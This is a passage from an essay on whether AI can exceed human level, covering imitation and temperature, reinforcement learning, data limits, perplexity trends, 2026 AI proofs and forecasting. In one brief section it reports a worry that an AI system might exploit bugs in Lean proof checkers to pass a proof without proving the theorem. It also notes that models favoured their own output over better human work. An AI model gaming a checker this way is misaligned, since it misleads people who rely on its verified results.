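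The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly 1500. The model with the 1000 limit was therefore about 500 points better than the best player it had learned from, and Elo's formula gives it an expected score of about 95 per cent against that player.

The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest choice. At temperature *T*, a model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, while the rest split evenly between six bad ones, at 10 per cent each. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it finds it with probability

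0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73 per cent.

At a temperature close to zero, the model finds the best move almost every time. In effect, the players it learned from vote on each move, and their errors cancel out because they are scattered. This also works if each player is good at different kinds of position, as long as the best move still gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues proved that at a temperature of 1, a model that imitates the players perfectly can't do better than the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. The imitation argument is therefore right about that case. In the experiments, most of the benefit of a low temperature came from large improvements in relatively few positions.

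The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the games. A vote doesn't help if too many players make the same mistake. If 50 per cent of players choose a tempting blunder and 30 per cent find the best move, a model at low temperature will choose the blunder every time.

The same is probably true of human writing. A model can filter out individual writers' errors, but it will reproduce a misconception that most of them share. Filtering also can't produce an idea that nobody has had. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by several of the same researchers, describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. The model can follow a different expert on each subject, or combine facts that different people knew into an answer that none of them gave. The second way matters most for science, since no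 scientist can read everything.

### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

After pretraining a model to imitate human writing, developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each correct attempt a 1 and each wrong one a 0. In a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

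When a model is rewarded for correct answers, it gets the highest reward by always being right, whatever people would have written. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. Its success rate with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students.

However, if all eight attempts fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would learn from fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight.

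Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token of pretraining text can provide at most about 16 bits, because a model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, perhaps after thousands of tokens of reasoning. But that bit may be worth more, because it shows whether the model's own method worked, information that may not be written down anywhere.

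### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

A model can't learn from successes it never has, so some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes it better at using abilities it already had. Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

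For example, suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and a harder one 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt at each problem rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving the harder one at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

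Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the base models in mathematics, programming and questions about images when each had a single attempt. When both had many attempts, the base models caught up and usually solved more problems. The base models also already produced the kind of correct reasoning that the trained models used. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did add new abilities.

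Counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts gets the right answer can be misleading. The competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would hit the right answer on about 23 per cent of the problems. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. By this standard, models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead in mathematics even with many attempts.

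Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row correctly. The model learned to apply longer chains of operations, but a model trained to copy correct solutions did not.

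A December 2025 study by Charlie Zhang and colleagues, which used artificial problems, helps to reconcile these results. They found that reinforcement learning adds ability when the problems are slightly too hard for the base model and pretraining included at least a little of the relevant material. It mainly sharpens existing skills on problems the model can already do, and does very little on problems far beyond the model's reach.

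The leading companies still describe the balance between pretraining and later training differently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Raschka similarly says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining provides knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts more weight on later training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing how well models predict text, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

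Comparisons between models suggest that the later stage matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, has risen almost twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. The change came around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, as we would expect if the two companies had adopted the same method at different times.

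However, the gains may be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work.

For long tasks, it makes little practical difference whether training adds a new ability or brings out one the model already has. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99.9 per cent a step, it will succeed more than a third of the time, even though it could already do every step before that training. Models trained in both stages have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so any limits of imitation did not keep these systems at the human level in mathematics.

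### When human text runs out

The supply of human writing could limit pretraining even if imitation does not. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. They projected that if trends continued, developers would be training models on all of it between 2026 and 2032. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo saw growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall," partly for this reason.

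Silver and Sutton expect AI to overcome the shortage by learning from experience. An AI agent would act over long periods, observe the results, and learn from rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or a patient's heart rate, instead of from a person's opinion of its plan. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. They also point out that a machine trained to imitate human thought 300 years ago would have explained the world with Newton's mechanics. To get beyond that, it would have had to make predictions and see them fail.

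Genewein and colleagues likewise think that data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and the real world may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. Such data has to include something new. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the unfiltered output of the last, the models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. A proof checker avoids much of this problem by rejecting false proofs, but most subjects don't have anything as reliable.

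### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Pretraining kept improving in 2025. In November 2026, Pachocki published a measure of it, log-perplexity, for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. Log-perplexity is calculated with the formula above, but on text the model has not seen. In Raschka's example, the model reads "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.37, the penalty is −ln 0.37 ≈ 0.99. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over every token in the test, and lower is better.

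OpenAI tested its models on some of its own source code. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while current models score below 0.8. When OpenAI's researchers switched to a newer model that scored about 0.76, it began to solve major open problems in mathematics one after another. These scores mean that the typical probability (a geometric mean) given to the correct token was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the newer model. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a correct text of 100 tokens *e*²³, or about ten billion, times as probable.

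The best a model can do at this task is reach the lowest possible score, which is the first term on the right of the formula. This term measures how much of the text no predictor could foresee, and nobody knows its value. Pachocki acknowledges that near this limit a small improvement in score might correspond to a big jump in ability. The scale also doesn't show what a model can do at each score, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

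The figures may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 and the word is one token, the penalty is ln 16 ≈ 2.77. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each, the average penalty per token is only 1.39, though the prediction is no better. Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's scores per token look better than they should.

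The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this on 19 models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Scores on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together, and using one kind of text rather than another hardly changed the results. That makes the criticism less worrying, although OpenAI's models could be different.

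Ivanov also found that among models with the same log-perplexity, newer ones scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index for each year between their release dates. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that progress (with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent) would have happened without better prediction.

OpenAI's models are a more extreme case. Mowshowitz notes that log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except in the larger GPT-4.5. So nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period seems to have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A model can apparently become much more capable without getting much better at predicting human writing.

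Then prediction began to improve quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give figures from four to ten times. One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rapid improvement may be partly catch-up and might not last.

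The broader measures of capability did not speed up at the same time. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning. That skill improved while log-perplexity was nearly flat, so total progress may have been steadier than progress in either one alone.

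## Mathematics in 2026

The mathematical problems that OpenAI's newer model began to solve are far more open-ended than chess or Go, because a proof can use ideas from any field, including ideas nobody has had yet. The results of 2026 are therefore the strongest evidence so far that the best human experts have not reached the ceiling in a field of original intellectual work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

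Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error at a trillion can't exceed about 1.1 million, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

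Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which he extended to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Computers had confirmed this for more than ten trillion zeros, but there are infinitely many.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a longstanding result about what fraction of the zeros must obey the rule. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalisation to a related family of functions. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis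 passes independent checks* (2026) says Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months and shows what an expert and an AI system can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded without the expert.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

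The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written programs accepted every step. Two of those programs have been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that he wrote one of them because AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen any AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

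So people could check the proof without understanding it, and they still understand little of it. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic staff and Claude rewrote the proof within five days in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

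### Which Navier–Stokes problem did AI solve?

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, or whether it can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. Jean Leray left this question open in 1934, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and are each worth $1 million.

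Accounts of what AI has settled differ because the prize has different rules for the two possible answers. A proof that flows stay smooth may assume that no outside force acts on the fluid, while a proof that a flow can blow up may add a smooth outside force. A forced blow-up can therefore win the prize while leaving open whether a fluid can also blow up without an outside force.

OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal model had proved that blow-up can happen, and Scientific American reported that the proof had a Lean certificate. The proof was probably for the forced version. Just before the announcement, Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) had described forced blow-ups that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had found for related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.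 On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes result that Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls stronger than OpenAI's. The new result needs no force, as the title of Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows.

The new proof for unforced Euler had a readable paper and a Lean version. The prize question has an answer, but the proof for unforced Navier–Stokes was readable but still incomplete in late November, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

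Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but readers can't use the computer check to judge whether the written argument is right.

### Permanents and four-dimensional spheres

Two more results came within two weeks of the Riemann proof. One concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of many more products, and the only difference is that some products in the determinant have minus signs. Those signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid in under a million steps. The fastest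 known formula for the permanent would take roughly 10³² steps.

In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. His conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, says that over ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of the grid's size. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists an earlier lower bound on the number of steps that is only slightly above the square of the grid's size. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of the full conjecture on 23 November, both with Lean versions. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but proving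 it does not settle P ≠ NP.

The other result is a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An internal OpenAI model produced it in six papers on 4 December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). In 1982 Michael Freedman showed that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of a sphere can be stretched into the standard four-dimensional sphere without tearing, though the stretching can leave creases. The conjecture held that a crease-free match always exists. (Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 dealt with three dimensions.) The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the standard one only with creases, and the main result has a Lean proof. Such a disproof is much harder than finding a number that breaks a rule, because it has to exclude every possible smooth match.

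### Counting solved problems

A few spectacular results may not represent the whole field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to measure the change by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. At most 31 were therefore resolved in those 34 years, an average of less than one a year, so the recent rate is at least 70 times as high. The analysis appeared two days before the Poincaré result, so the true figure is already higher.

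The ranking measures fame, which is only a rough guide to importance or difficulty. A count also gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a problem that two or three strong specialists might have solved together. An alternative is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to compare problems by importance. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500. ProofAtlas sometimes ranks a problem and its generalisation separately, so one proof can account for more than one entry.

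A problem's fame is a useful measure, though, for judging whether human intelligence is a ceiling for AI. Many obscure problems are open only because few people have tried them. Mathematicians have had strong reasons to try the famous ones, so neglect can't easily explain a sudden run of solutions.

The count also leaves out failures. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. OpenAI considered 63 per cent of these fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those the model tried. Another 27 per cent of the released results were special cases. About 42 per cent of the 372 had complete Lean certificates, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. A mathematician might match the 6 per cent success rate on hard problems, but would need many lifetimes to attempt 4,000.

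djbinder's figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a program can sometimes do by searching through enough cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share for AI in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372.

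### Speed, breadth or insight?

A machine could solve more problems than people because it works faster, knows more, keeps trying longer or has better ideas. Only having better ideas is clearly what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence.

In the earlier results, AI's advantage over experts seemed to be mostly breadth. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, worked on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. But no expert could have done so in all the fields at once.

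Breadth mattered in 2026 too. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone knows all of that well enough to use it. The fluid results also built on a human strategy. Tao (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised a way to construct a blow-up in stages. They add a small, rapid ripple to a flow, which amplifies the ripple until it dominates, and then they add the next. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, extended this method to work with a smooth force.

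Persistence explains less of the AI's success than the length of the Riemann proof suggests. Each of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an OpenAI estimate that the tokens for ten results published in August would have cost about $2,000 in total. At these prices, the model can't have found the solutions by trying everything.

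Several mathematicians saw real ideas in the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a personal trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field. OpenAI's model used it in two solutions to problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". Another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered one of the results science fiction. It was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also credits the October papers with clever new ideas, and expects that mathematicians could do many new things with those ideas once they understood them.

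Sauer's example shows why it is hard to separate breadth from insight. Humans invented the trick, but nobody had seen that it would solve those two problems. Tao said in a March interview, quoted by Williams, that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. A system that knows every area has a great advantage in finding connections. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether Alpöge and Claude also created a new type of mathematics.

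Some mathematicians object to counting theorems. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Tao (2026) warned in early September that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might settle the question but spoil it as a source of further advances. Buckmaster compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, but De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics can be "solved" as people say chess has been. If understanding is the goal, AI has not yet shown that it is superhuman at mathematics as a whole. It has shown that it is superhuman at proving and disproving precise statements, which is what the best mathematicians were trying to do on these problems.

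### Work that no program can check

The evidence from ordinary office work is much less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The nearest to a success was an analysis of a data centre, which two Claude models did about as well as a contractor.

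On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses are surprising because the same generation of systems proved VP ≠ VNP. The result shows that superhuman ability at proving theorems hasn't carried over to competence at everything skilled researchers do. It doesn't show that models are worse than a typical person, because Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation with expert staff.

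In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly. The gap can grow while both abilities improve, if one improves faster. Williams similarly raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

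### A lasting limit or a lag in training?

One explanation for the gap is that developers have so far trained models mainly on work that a computer can grade. Experts can grade a research report, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. If this explanation is right, the gap will shrink as developers find better ways to grade open-ended work.

Another explanation is that good feedback on such work will always be scarce. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and luck may affect them as much as skill does. A model that learns from human grades may also get stuck at the level its graders can recognise. That level can be higher than the graders' own, since it is often easier to recognise good work than to produce it, but it might not be much higher.

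Epoch's results offer some support to each side. Two models that tie on benchmarks differed by 17 points on real work, so how developers build models apparently affects open-ended performance. That would be surprising if a fixed limit were holding all models back. But the cheapest way to get more grades is to use models as graders, and models that prefer their own output to better human work would reward the faults that need correcting.

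If the gap is a lag, models should improve on Epoch's tasks once developers train them on plenty of expert feedback, and the improvement should extend to kinds of work the experts never graded. If models level off below the staff standard despite that feedback, while still improving at mathematics, a lasting limit becomes more likely. Even then, the cause could be a poor training method rather than a limit on machines in general.

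Mathematics could provide its own test, because choosing which questions to ask is an open-ended task. Nearly all the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed. Claude's improved result about zeros, from August, was a small exception. Anthropic describes it as an unintended by-product of the request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can't check whether a question is worth asking. It would be better evidence if mathematicians took up an AI system's questions and definitions and were still learning from them years later.

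## Forecasting and persuasion, where a ceiling near human level was predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

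They think machines far outperform people only where a human weakness is decisive, such as slow calculation in chess. Most work doesn't reward very fast calculation. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. They expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no amount of skill can remove, because so much depends on chance. They also think people are already close to the limit this sets. If they are right, even a superintelligence could do little better at either than a good team of people.

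The prediction is part of a broader argument that capability is not the same as power, but we can test it separately. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as running out of patience, or saying "80 per cent" about things that happen only 70 per cent of the time. If a machine outperforms people mainly because it is more patient, people could still disagree about whether the prediction was right.

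### How much of a forecaster's error is unavoidable?

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

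Somebody who says 0.6 can expect

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22.

In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the irreducible error. Here it accounts for 0.21 of the weaker forecaster's expected score of 0.22, so perfect judgement would reduce that score by less than 5%.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. On any one question, the perfect forecaster's score is 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't, so luck can easily outweigh an average advantage of 0.01. The expected gap would reach twice the typical noise only after about 340 independent questions like this one. In a tournament with a hundred questions, a good forecaster could easily tie with a perfect one.

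But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that 0.7 is the best estimate anyone can make from the news, and that a more diligent forecaster also reads some local documents. Half the time these raise the chance to 0.9, and half the time they lower it to 0.5. The expected score falls to

½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.045 + 0.125 = 0.17.

So whether an error is irreducible depends on what information the forecaster has. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if trained people already find nearly all the useful information and use it well.

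Experts' forecasting records have been a poor guide to what other people could achieve, let alone machines. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic specialists and waited to see which came true. In 2005, Tetlock reported that the specialists did barely better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Ten years later, he and Dan Gardner described a small group of "superforecasters" who were much better.

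### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Chaos limits more than long-range weather forecasts. In any chaotic system, an initial error ε₀ grows to ε₀*e*^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ is the growth rate. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, which gives

time horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large improvements in precision extend it modestly. Instruments a million times as precise extend it by only ln(1,000,000) ≈ 14 times the interval 1/λ. If errors grow 2.7-fold each day, for example, the improvement adds about two weeks.

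Pinball shows how severe this can be. If each bounce off a round bumper multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than a centimetre within twelve bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position and speed exactly, so no amount of intelligence could predict a long game.

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts used this mathematics to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. They concluded that chaos sets a provably low ceiling on some kinds of prediction. A superintelligence might still predict averages, as climate scientists do when they can't predict the weather on a particular day, but in some systems even the averages change unpredictably. They also asked whether people are chaotic. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can be, but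 nobody knows whether the whole brain magnifies atomic noise into different behaviour. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how a person would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

One reply is that a system can control things it can't predict. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it, without calculating twelve bounces ahead. Roofs protect people from weather they can't predict a month in advance. Small, frequent corrections can steer a chaotic system, as long as somebody keeps watching it. Chaos therefore limits a machine that only answers questions more than it limits one that can keep acting.

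The limit is also hard to determine, even for the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the forecast horizon might be finite however good the measurements, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. The formula above uses a single growth rate, so it overstates how much very precise measurements would extend the horizon. Meteorologists have usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

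Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim suggested in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) that this limit may be too low. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather records. For forecasts throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the model's output matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. Errors ten days ahead fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

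Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the right starting conditions. When they put the same conditions into a different model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, probably because many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Models of this type may also fail to magnify tiny errors the way the real atmosphere does. The experiment is a reason to doubt the two-week figure, but it doesn't establish a longer one.

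Chaos limits people and machines alike, so it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction only if people already forecast nearly as far ahead as the system allows. Nobody has measured λ for elections or wars, so the best available evidence is how well machines forecast compared with experts.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Claims that AI had caught up with expert forecasters began before there was good evidence for them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched experts on ForecastBench, the most widely used academic test, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecasters. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, points out that the questions in this comparison already had answers when the system made its forecasts. A web search can then find pages written after the event. The developers found such pages in 1.65 per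 cent of their search results.

Tests on events that have not yet happened avoid this problem, and people still did better than AI on them in early 2026. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.039 for superforecasters and about 0.059 for the best AI system on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions.

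The gap closed within months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI system to do slightly better than the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. On questions generated from data such as share prices, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Over both kinds of question combined, Cassi's system was still slightly behind, but chance could easily explain the difference.

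By the autumn, superforecasters and the best AI systems had almost identical scores on ForecastBench. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which somebody who is always certain and always right gets 100 and somebody who always says 50 per cent gets 50. Harford reported 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Both of the top scores correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097, and nobody knows how much of that error the best possible forecaster could avoid.

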